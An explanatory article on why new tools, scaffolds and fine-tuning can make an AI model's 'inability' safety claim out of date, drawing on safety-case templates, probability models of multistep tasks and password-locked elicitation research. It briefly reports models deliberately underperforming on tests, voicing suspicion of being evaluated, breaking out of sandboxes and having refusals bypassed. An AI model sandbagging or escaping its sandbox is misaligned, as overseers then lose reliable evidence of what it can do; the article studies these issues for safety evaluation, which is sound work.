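# When new tools and access make an AI model's capability assessment out of date

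## What does it mean to say that a model cannot do something dangerous?

Developers of large AI models usually test them before release for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. If they find that a model lacks such an ability, they often cite this as a reason that release is safe. But the finding applies to the conditions of the test. After release, the same model may get a web browser or permission to run code, and outside programmers may build new software around it. Whether the finding still holds then depends on exactly what the developer claimed, which can be unclear.

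A capability evaluation tests what a model can do by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, further training or more computation to get a model to show its full ability in such a test. A safeguard is a measure, such as trained refusal or an output filter, that stops a model from using an ability it has. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given context. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries already use safety cases.

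The remaining terms concern ways to equip a model. A scaffold is software around a model that plans its steps, calls tools and feeds the results back to it. A tool call is model output that the scaffold treats as an instruction to run a program, such as a web search. The context window is the amount of text and other input that a model can take into account at once. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. It changes the model's weights, which are the numbers that store what the model has learned in training. Computer use means operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would.

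### The argument written out: a template for cyberattack

Developers mostly leave the step from test scores to safety unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) spells out that step for one danger, the use of AI to attack computer systems. It calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument, which claims that a system is not capable of some harmful thing, even with no safeguards in place. A short companion from the British government's AI Security Institute, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, adds that anyone who cites a capability evaluation to show that a system is safe is implicitly making this argument.

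The template is a tree of claims. The top claim is a broad one that nobody can test directly (the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk), and each level below replaces it with narrower claims until an evaluation result can support them. Some steps divide a claim into parts, while others replace a claim about the real world with a claim about a test. The second kind is more fragile because it depends on a further claim that the test represents the world well enough.

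The claim is first narrowed to a risk model, which consists of a threat actor, a type of harm and a target. In the worked example, the AI system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. This person might be a data analyst with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, up to $1,000 to spend and several weeks to work. Help counts as dangerous if it raises the non-expert to the level of the next actor up, an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues recommend evaluating at least the easiest risk models, since a system that cannot help with the least demanding attacks probably cannot help with harder ones.

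Evaluators cannot test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so the next step is to choose a proxy task. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. Each set has a score threshold that corresponds to an apprentice's ability. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers in a study may not have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers.

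The next element is the evaluation setup. The evaluator can have people work through the tasks with the model as a chat assistant, or can run the model as an agent that attempts them alone or with occasional hints. The agent version needs its own test because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent from the model with freely available software, and that agent might do better than the attacker would by chatting. The last element is the result, which is that the score stayed below the threshold in each setup. These scores are the only part of the tree that the developer has measured, and the rest is argument about what they mean.

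One of those supporting arguments is that the evaluation did not under-elicit the model. Goemans and colleagues call it sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms, and prosaic under-elicitation when the evaluators' effort falls short of what the threat actor in the risk model could foreseeably achieve. Modest effort may be enough if the threat actor is a novice. If it is a state, evaluators should use the best known methods, including browsers and other tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and keep revising them until further work brings little improvement. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no method that would predictably produce a large gain.

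The template also includes defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail despite its evidence. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly. A state might have a private database of vulnerabilities and get better results from fine-tuning the model on it than the evaluators could. People who discover a better way to equip a model might keep it to themselves. For the last two defeaters, Goemans and colleagues propose setting the threshold conservatively enough that some improvement in the field would not yet give the model a dangerous ability.

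Evaluators could also keep their methods current by watching which enhancements other people apply to similar models already in use. Goemans and colleagues suggest checking public leaderboards for AI agents, such as those of SWE-bench (software repair) and Cybench (security exercises), along with code repositories and preprint servers. They admit that evaluators' view of these enhancements is always imperfect.

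A revision protocol appears in a different branch of the tree. Goemans and colleagues separate conventional attacks, which evaluators can test for, from novel ones, which by definition nobody can list in advance. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release, an emergency procedure for taking the system offline, and a written protocol for revising the safety case when its context changes, for example when the threat landscape changes. They do not explicitly link this protocol to the leaderboards. If a new scaffold doubled the scores of similar models on conventional exercises six months after release, a sensible developer would treat that as a change of context, but would have to write that trigger into the protocol. Even a good protocol has limits. The paper also lists as defeaters that harm may arrive faster than monitoring can catch it and that a company has strong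 reasons not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model.

### What a model could do, and what it can do now

A new scaffold or tool does not change a model's weights, so in one sense the model is no more capable than before, though in another it plainly is. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, published in 2023 by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, provides terms for the two senses. It defines affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has available, such as internet access or a code interpreter.

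They then define three sets of behaviour:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do "given any hypothetical set of available affordances", whether or not it can get them from where it is. A chatbot saved on a disk and never loaded still has the absolute capability to chat.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it currently has. A system that could browse the web, but has no connection, is not contextually capable of browsing.
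- *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual ones plus whatever becomes possible through affordances that the system could eventually obtain from its current situation. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided; with a browser it could find an online calculator, which puts the sum within reach.

Under these definitions, a new affordance enlarges the contextual and reachable sets but does not change the absolute set. Fine-tuning can change the absolute set, and so can a new prompt, because Sharkey and colleagues count instructions and attached databases as part of the system, along with the weights. Their example is a system prompt that contains the manual for attack software, from which the model might learn a new skill. The two kinds of change often happen together. A plug-in, for example, gives the model an interface, which is an affordance, and also adds instructions for using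 it to the prompt.

The distinction is still useful for avoiding a common mistake. Testing a model without web access reveals something about its contextual capabilities in that setting, but does not justify claims about its absolute capabilities. According to Sharkey and colleagues, behavioural tests can show that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities, but "cannot conclusively show" that it is not. Ruling a behaviour out confidently would require understanding the model's internal workings, and the researchers judged the methods for doing so to be in their infancy.

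### The claim in exact form

A model version together with its affordances, settings and safeguards makes up a configuration. With that word it is possible to write an inability claim precisely. Let *m* be the model, *a* the actor using it, *t* the task, *C* a stated set of configurations and *θ* the threshold. The claim is then:

> For every configuration *c* in *C*, the probability that *a* succeeds at *t* using *m* in configuration *c* is less than *θ*.

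The model must be unable to do the dangerous thing even without safeguards, so *C* has to include configurations that have none. If users may fine-tune the model, *C* also has to include the fine-tuned copies, even though their weights differ from the original's.

This claim covers every configuration in *C*, but evaluators test only a few. The best score among those few is a lower limit on what the best configuration in *C* can do, and the claim needs an upper limit. Only the argument about elicitation can connect the two, by giving grounds to think that no untried configuration would do much better than the best one tested. The margin is the distance from the best measured score to *θ*, which is how much better an untried configuration could do without refuting the claim. In a hypothetical case where the threshold is 40% of tasks and the best score is 15%, an untried scaffold would have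 to add 25 percentage points to refute the claim. If the best score were 35%, five points would be enough. The AI Security Institute accordingly holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold.

If any configuration in *C* reaches the threshold, the claim is false, however many others failed. It was already false when the developer made it, even if nobody had thought to try that combination of tools. A configuration outside *C* cannot refute the claim. If the developer claimed that the model could not do something dangerous without internet access and later adds a browser, the original claim may still be true, but it never covered the product that customers now have.

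How the developer describes *C* therefore matters. A list of named tools and settings stays fixed, so it covers less and less of what people use as the product changes. Goemans and colleagues instead ask about a "realistic setting", with the enhancements and affordances that are practical and typical. That set grows as practice changes, so a standing claim about typical use may become false even if the developer hasn't changed the model. An explicit list seems safer for an assessment that other people will have to check, since a reader can at least see which new configurations fall outside it, but the developer then has to keep looking for those configurations.

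One configuration in which a model succeeds is enough to show that it *can* do something dangerous, and adding a tool in another configuration does not undo that result. A finding that a model cannot do something is less secure, because new tools or access could overturn it.

### Inability is different from refusal

A model can also score zero because it refuses to try. Goemans and colleagues distinguish inability from two other arguments for safety. In a control argument, the system cannot cause the harm given its existing safeguards; in a trustworthiness argument, it could cause the harm but consistently behaves well. Sharkey and colleagues class refusal as a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way. GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful content, but users who got around the refusals showed that it was able to.

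Refusal and inability are easy to confuse in a table of results. RemoteExploitBench is a set of tasks built on known flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical documentation, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra refused every task when its safeguards were on, while the specialised GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. Neither result measures what Astra could have done, because Astra's zero reflects refusals and the 95% comes from a different model. For its exploit-building results, OpenAI used a version of Astra with the wider access that it gives to security defenders, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that those results do not reflect the default configuration.

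The same distinction separates two Anthropic products, Fable and Mythos, which are one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a suitable purpose can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An outsider who tested Fable on a set of hacking exercises could therefore end up scoring Opus 4.8 on some of them.

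A broken safeguard does not refute an inability claim. If someone finds a prompt that gets past Fable's filters, any control argument that relied on those filters is weakened, but a claim that the underlying model cannot design a novel weapon is unaffected because it never depended on them. A new tool can also refute an inability claim while every safeguard works as intended. The developer must then decide whether safeguards that had been a backup can serve as the main defence. Evidence about safeguards also differs from evidence about ability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither figure measures what the models could do if they complied.

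Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails a test, is harder to separate from inability because the results can look the same. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought current models very unlikely to be capable of it, and they regarded fine-tuning on successful examples as a partial check. More recently, Help Net Security reported that both versions of Claude 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that cannot recognise a test has little opportunity to fail it on purpose. Developers can no longer count on models lacking that ability, though suspecting a test does not mean a model will deliberately fail it.

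### Which inability claims developers still make

OpenAI no longer claims that its strongest models are unable to carry out cyberattacks. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for grading dangerous abilities. A model meets this threshold if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's evidence included an attack chain that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer beneath. OpenAI said that Astra has this ability "with the right tools and access", which is how one would expect a finding about what a model can do to be worded.

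Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so there is no higher cyber level that Astra could fall below. OpenAI still released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. The case for release rests on safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating on 5 November, up from High for the previous version, and limited it to a small group of vetted customers.

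Anthropic still claims that its models cannot do certain dangerous things, but at higher thresholds than before. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the release, says that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and claims "with some uncertainty" that it falls short of the threshold for novel ones. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the claim about novel weapons. It also said that the company saw "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, which describes the evidence and is a weaker claim than saying the model cannot develop them. It added that internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of Anthropic's own development on a sustained basis.

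Anthropic withdrew its claim about the pace of development that autumn. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the next system card by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic maintained in November that Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace of its AI research. The commentary cites a central estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which leaves hardly any margin because it includes the threshold. A day after the release, according to thezvi, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had determined the threshold to be met, because its policy covers acceleration that the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. The company based that determination on future models and did not concede that any current model had doubled the pace.

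Safety arguments that now rely mostly on safeguards still depend on some inability claims. The AI Security Institute explains that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse by people must still argue that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for example, begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its later claims concern alignment and ways of mitigating harm. According to thezvi, Anthropic found these covert capabilities stronger in Mythos 5.2, but still too weak to undermine the argument.

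Thresholds can change as well as scores. Between its previous risk report and the August one, Anthropic updated its policy's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing before and after the update. Some thresholds are also unclear. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the one for novel biological weapons, but complains that the company does not make clear what result would have changed its mind, and raises the same question about its upper cyber tier. Without a stated *θ*, outsiders cannot work out the margin, which is how much a new tool could raise the model's score before the claim stopped being true.

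## How can a new tool change what an unchanged model can do?

A model's score on a dangerous task can rise from almost zero to about 50% without any change to its weights. This can happen because such tasks usually have many steps, and failure at one can end the attempt. A model that is good at every step but one will nearly always fail the whole task, and its low score makes it look weak in general. A tool that fixes the weak step can let the model complete the task, because it could already do the other steps.

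### A chain with one weak step

Suppose that a task has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and that *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gets step *i* right. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing the task is the product:

> P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a task has five steps, and a model succeeds at four of them with probability 0.9 each and at the other with probability 0.02. It then completes the task about 1.3% of the time. A tool that raises the weak step to 0.8 increases the overall success rate to about 52%, while a tool that makes one of the strong steps perfect increases it only to about 1.5%. No improvement to the strong steps could raise the overall rate above 2%, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor.

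If the threshold for danger were 40%, a single tool could take a model that scores 1.3% past it, even though the margin seems wide. The total score doesn't show which step is weak, or whether it is the only weak step.

In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical statements. They tested the model with every combination of three tools. Without any tools, it translated 19.75% of the theorems faithfully. Drafts from a specialised translation model raised this to 24.5%, and a tool for looking up definitions raised it to 33%. Access to the Lean compiler, which reports errors so that the model can correct them, raised it to 61.25%. An AI judge scored the translations, but a human expert who reviewed 138 of the accepted ones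 rejected only three.

A model may also lack information that a task requires. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that have to work with a user, includes tasks that depend on facts only the user knows. The paper reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of tasks when it could not get those facts and 78.1% when it had them from the start.

### Tools that matter only in combination

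In a second invented task, the model has a 0.9 chance of success on each of three steps, and chances of 0.02 and 0.05 on the other two. Tool A raises the 0.02 to 0.8, and tool B raises the 0.05 to 0.8.

| Configuration | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.9³ × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.07% |
| Tool A only | 0.9³ × 0.8 × 0.05 | 2.9% |
| Tool B only | 0.9³ × 0.02 × 0.8 | 1.2% |
| Both tools | 0.9³ × 0.8 × 0.8 | 47% |

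An evaluator who tested the tools separately and added the gains would expect the pair to succeed about 4% of the time. The interaction, meaning the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains, is about 43 percentage points. Multiplying the baseline success rate by each tool's improvement, 40-fold for A and 16-fold for B, would give the right answer here. But the evaluator would need to measure the baseline to find those ratios, and at a 0.07% success rate, 100 attempts would produce no successes 93% of the time.

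Measured interactions can be positive or negative. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes an agent with two feedback channels, one for remembered facts and one for learned skills. Compared with having neither, the fact channel alone added 0.7 points to the success rate, the skill channel alone subtracted 2.5, and the two together added 3.5, which is 5.3 points more than the sum of their separate effects. This is the pattern in the table on a much smaller scale, but the evidence is weak. With 600 runs in each condition, the standard error on the 5.3-point interaction would be about four points if the runs were independent.

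When one tool already fixes a weakness, adding another that fixes the same weakness tends to help little. In the Lean experiment, the model did no better with all three tools (60.5%) than with the compiler alone, because the compiler's error messages already exposed the mistakes that looking up definitions would have prevented. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office-assistant agents in simulated workspaces, reports a similar result for two additions to the scaffold, labelled "skills" and "meta". For the more capable models, either one alone raised task success from near zero to about 55–60%, and adding the other brought little further improvement.

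Adding components can also make a model perform worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components on a small model with 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 24% with all five components and 43% with the best three. Both figures are rough because the test had only 100 problems. Still, an evaluator who tested the model only with all five components would have seriously underestimated it.

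Testing components only individually or all together is therefore not enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that removing a component from a configuration measures its contribution only in that configuration. Ten optional tools give 1,024 combinations, so evaluators need some idea of which tools fix which steps before they choose which combinations to test.

### When steps are linked or the model can try again

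Real steps are rarely independent, so it is a mistake to measure each one separately and multiply the results. Multiplication still works if each factor is the probability of success at that step *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) builds its cyberattack scenario this way.

Multiplying a model's scores on separate tasks can greatly underestimate how often it completes a chain of them. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. On the longest chains, the models' success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their scores on the separate tasks. Part of the gap may come from the test's design. The links between tasks were sparse, and successful runs typically made fewer than 20 calls, so some of the nominal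 steps were evidently not needed.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) modeled a cyberattack and got a success probability of 0.084 by multiplying the estimates for each phase, but 0.60 from evidence about the complete chain. The paper leaves this sevenfold difference as an open question. An evaluator who concluded from the lower figure that an AI model couldn't carry out the attack could be badly wrong.

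Improving a step that is already strong usually matters little, but it can matter more when later steps depend on its output. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that an attacker's reconnaissance may always succeed in the sense that it produces something. If AI makes the result better, the benefit appears later, for example as a higher chance of evading antivirus software. A tool that seemed to help only with an easy step would then also help with a hard one.

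An error can also make later errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for a coding agent running on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made the next one harder, or the task may have been harder to begin with.

Retries can raise the chance of success as much as a better tool can. If the model can make 50 independent attempts at the step with a 0.02 chance of success, it will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In the first example, that raises the chance of completing the whole task from 1.3% to about 42%. The model must be able to tell when an attempt has failed, for example by using a compiler or a test program, and the failure must do no lasting damage. Someone attacking a practice system can fail 49 times without consequence, but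 a real defender might notice the third attempt. Retries also help little if the model lacks a piece of knowledge and makes the same mistake each time.

Researchers still disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task, where minutes are measured by how long a human would take. This is the independent-steps model applied to time. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. The same paper argues that the data cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the risk within each task were constant. Repeated runs of the same task could distinguish between the two explanations.

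### A proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, makes the argument about combinations in logic instead of probabilities. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. The framework starts from a set *V* of capabilities, which can be skills of a model, software tools or even services that people provide. It has four further definitions:

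- A *rule* (*S*, *T*) means that a system with everything in *S* also gets everything in *T*.
- The *closure* of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the system ends up with after applying the rules until they add nothing new.
- The *forbidden set* *F* contains the capabilities that the system must never reach.
- The *safe region* contains every starting set whose closure includes nothing from *F*.

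The theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be in the safe region while their union is outside it. The proof needs only two capabilities, *u₁* and *u₂*, a forbidden third, *f*, and the rule that *u₁* and *u₂* together give *f*. A system with only *u₁* or only *u₂* cannot reach *f*, but a system with both can. For instance, *u₁* might be skill at finding flaws in a certain program, *u₂* a connection to a machine that runs it, and *f* the ability to break into that machine.

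If every rule had a single precondition, a combined system could reach only what one of its parts could already reach. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old, and that computer security has dealt for decades with permissions that become dangerous in combination. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the framework is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a database query language in which combinations can also produce results that no part produces alone.

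The theorem shows that unsafe combinations of safe parts can exist, but not that they are common. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6% contained at least one dependency on two or more things at once. These dependencies had no particular connection to danger. An automated rule identified many of them, and checks on two further datasets were still pending.

Spera's framework also leaves out most of what makes real assessments difficult. A capability is either present or absent, it lasts forever once gained, and using it takes no skill, time or money. Spera leaves a version with probabilities as an open problem. In this framework, removing a capability from a safe set always leaves a safe set, so a developer could clear every smaller configuration by testing the largest. That shortcut fails in practice because removing components can improve performance, as it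 did for the small model that scored 24% with five components and 43% with three. A given combination is quick to check if the rules are known, but nobody can list all the rules for a real model.

The paper's separate theorem that each added capability brings diminishing returns is false as stated. In the three-capability example, starting from nothing, *u₁* and *u₂* each add one capability alone but add three together. This mistake undermines the paper's guarantee for a method of choosing which capabilities to add, but doesn't affect the result about safe parts.

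### How large the gains have been

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) wrote the standard early survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques matched a more than fivefold increase in training computation, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

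These figures were rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers by researchers who had reason to choose benchmarks that favored their methods. They suspected that combining techniques would bring diminishing returns but had too little data to tell. Several of the techniques also changed the model's weights, so the survey covers more than new tools for an unchanged model.

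Later studies usually keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software-repair benchmark that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For the stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%. The narrower range could mean that better models depend less on their scaffolds, but it could also arise because scores close to the top of a benchmark have less room to differ. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a more recent comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another.

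*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median range of 15.6 points on public leaderboards between scaffolds running the same model. Different teams built those systems, so some of the range reflects how much effort each team put in. Resubmissions of the same scaffold and model also differed, by a median of 5.4 points.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the choice among three scaffolds explained only 0.3% of the variation in success across three models and 642 coding tasks. But even the simplest scaffold let the model run commands, which is enough to read, search and edit files. The other two added more convenient tools for the same work. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a model gets a kind of access it did not have before.

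An old model can also perform better because newer models get better at building scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini did better with scaffolds it wrote for itself, and better still with scaffolds that stronger models wrote. Theory also gives a reason to expect a scaffold to add ability of its own. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows, under an unproven assumption in complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems that a model limited to a short chain of reasoning cannot.

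### When a tool adds nothing

A model benefits from a tool only if it recognises that it needs the tool, operates it correctly and uses the result. A weak model may fail at these added steps. Davidson and colleagues noted that small versions of Toolformer, an early model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, struggled to learn to use their tools.

Stronger models can fail to benefit as well. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found no consistent gain from tools for agents that work with images, partly because many tool calls only confirmed what the model could already work out. On the visual tasks of *AgentVista* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.4% both with web search and with no tools. Image-processing tools raised the score to 17.2%, so search had apparently not helped with the step where the model was weak. *EngTrace* (2025) reports that a code interpreter hardly changed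 two models' scores on engineering problems, but one of them was already near the maximum.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a different scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. To support a claim that a model can't do one dangerous task, evaluators need to compare results task by task, because the average over a hundred other tasks may be irrelevant.

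Sometimes the step most likely to fail is physical, such as obtaining a controlled material or carrying out laboratory work, and a better search engine cannot do it. If that step succeeds 2% of the time, the whole chain cannot succeed more often than that. This is a good reason to discount many software tools, but it may not apply if the attacker already has the material or the laboratory, or if the model can control physical equipment. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 system that connected a language model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals.

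### More ability, a failed safeguard or a longer reach

A new tool can make a model more dangerous without making it more able, but it can also increase what the model is able to do. Suppose a developer connects a model to a terminal, where it can type commands. If the model can now complete an attack that it couldn't complete before, even with its safeguards removed, its ability in that configuration has grown. This can refute an earlier claim that the model was unable to carry out such an attack.

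Suppose instead that the model could always have carried out the attack, but a filter on its chat replies used to block the instructions. The filter doesn't check what the model types into the terminal, so the attack now goes through. The safeguard has failed, but the model can do no more than before, so any inability claim that was correct before is still correct.

A tool may also let a model use an unchanged ability on a larger scale. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails writes them no better after it gets an email account, but it can now send thousands. The account does not affect a claim that the model cannot write emails above some level of persuasiveness, although the expected harm is much greater. It could, however, make false a claim that the model cannot run a fraud campaign by itself, because sending the emails is one of the steps. Whether the account affects the claim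 therefore depends on how the developer worded the task.

Evaluators can often tell the cases apart by testing the old and new configurations with safeguards on and off. If the score with safeguards off rises, the model can do more. If harmful completions rise only with safeguards on, the safeguards have become less effective. A change in reach may not show up in either comparison, because the model succeeds at each task as often as before. Evaluators therefore also have to ask how many people or systems each success can now affect.

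## What does fine-tuning access change?

Fine-tuning access lets users train a released model further on their own data or rewards. This training changes the weights, so the user ends up with a different model from the one the developer tested. How different it can be depends on how much of the training the user controls.

### Forms of access

In supervised fine-tuning, the user supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give, and training makes similar answers more likely. Some vendors sell this as a service: the customer uploads the examples and the vendor runs the training. According to *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the customer controls only the data. The vendor controls the model's architecture, the optimisation process and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. The vendor can also screen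 the data and monitor how people use the finished model.

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model with a grader, a program that scores answers, instead of a set of correct answers. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, explains that the service samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the customer's grader and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The customer must be able to recognise a good answer but does not have to write one. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and automatically screens every training file before use. The guide also warns that the method cannot improve a model's performance on a task where its success rate is 0%, because there are no successes to reinforce.

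Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on any data with any method, and can run the result where no vendor can monitor it. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, built its own coding model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued the model's pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, using mostly code. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning with the same tools that the finished product would have. OpenAI's service offered nothing comparable to continued pretraining.

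### Who can fine-tune which models

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027.

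OpenAI's fine-tuning platform never let the public train the company's strongest models of 2026. In a forum thread from May, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer complained that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 variants and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. At launch, OpenAI limited reinforcement fine-tuning to verified organisations but let any paying customer use supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 nano, McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*.

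Early commercial fine-tuning services were also poor at teaching models new facts. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by training them on updated information such as revised medical guidelines. On average, the models then answered 19% of new questions about that information correctly. The two Gemini models learned essentially nothing. The result is two years old and concerns particular services, so it is weak evidence of what someone with full weights could do today.

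Users can fully fine-tune an open-weight model from the day it is released, so any claim that the model can't do something has to cover fine-tuned versions from the start.

### New ability, hidden ability and weaker refusals

A model may do better on a dangerous task after fine-tuning because it learned something new, because it is showing an ability that earlier tests missed, or because it stopped refusing. Each explanation has different consequences for a claim that the model can't do the task.

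Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals affects arguments that rely on safeguards, but not the claim about what the model is capable of. This weakening can happen by accident. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data raised a model's rate of harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%.

If fine-tuning reveals an ability that the tests missed, the original assessment understated what the model could do. If fine-tuning teaches a new ability, the original assessment may have been correct, but it does not apply to the new version. Either result can refute a claim that covers fine-tuned versions. The difference matters more for a claim about a model that only its developer can fine-tune, because users might still draw out a hidden ability with a clever prompt.

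The amount of fine-tuning needed helps show whether a model learned a skill or already had it. A few examples cannot teach a model to program, so if it programs well after fine-tuning on them, it must already have had most of the ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

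On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the password-locked capability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject often unlocked the capability in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on answers from a weaker model, performance usually stalled below the level the password would have unlocked, no matter how many answers they added. They pointed out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

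Reinforcement learning worked without any examples, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded on its own. OpenAI tells its customers about the same limit. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated was very bad.

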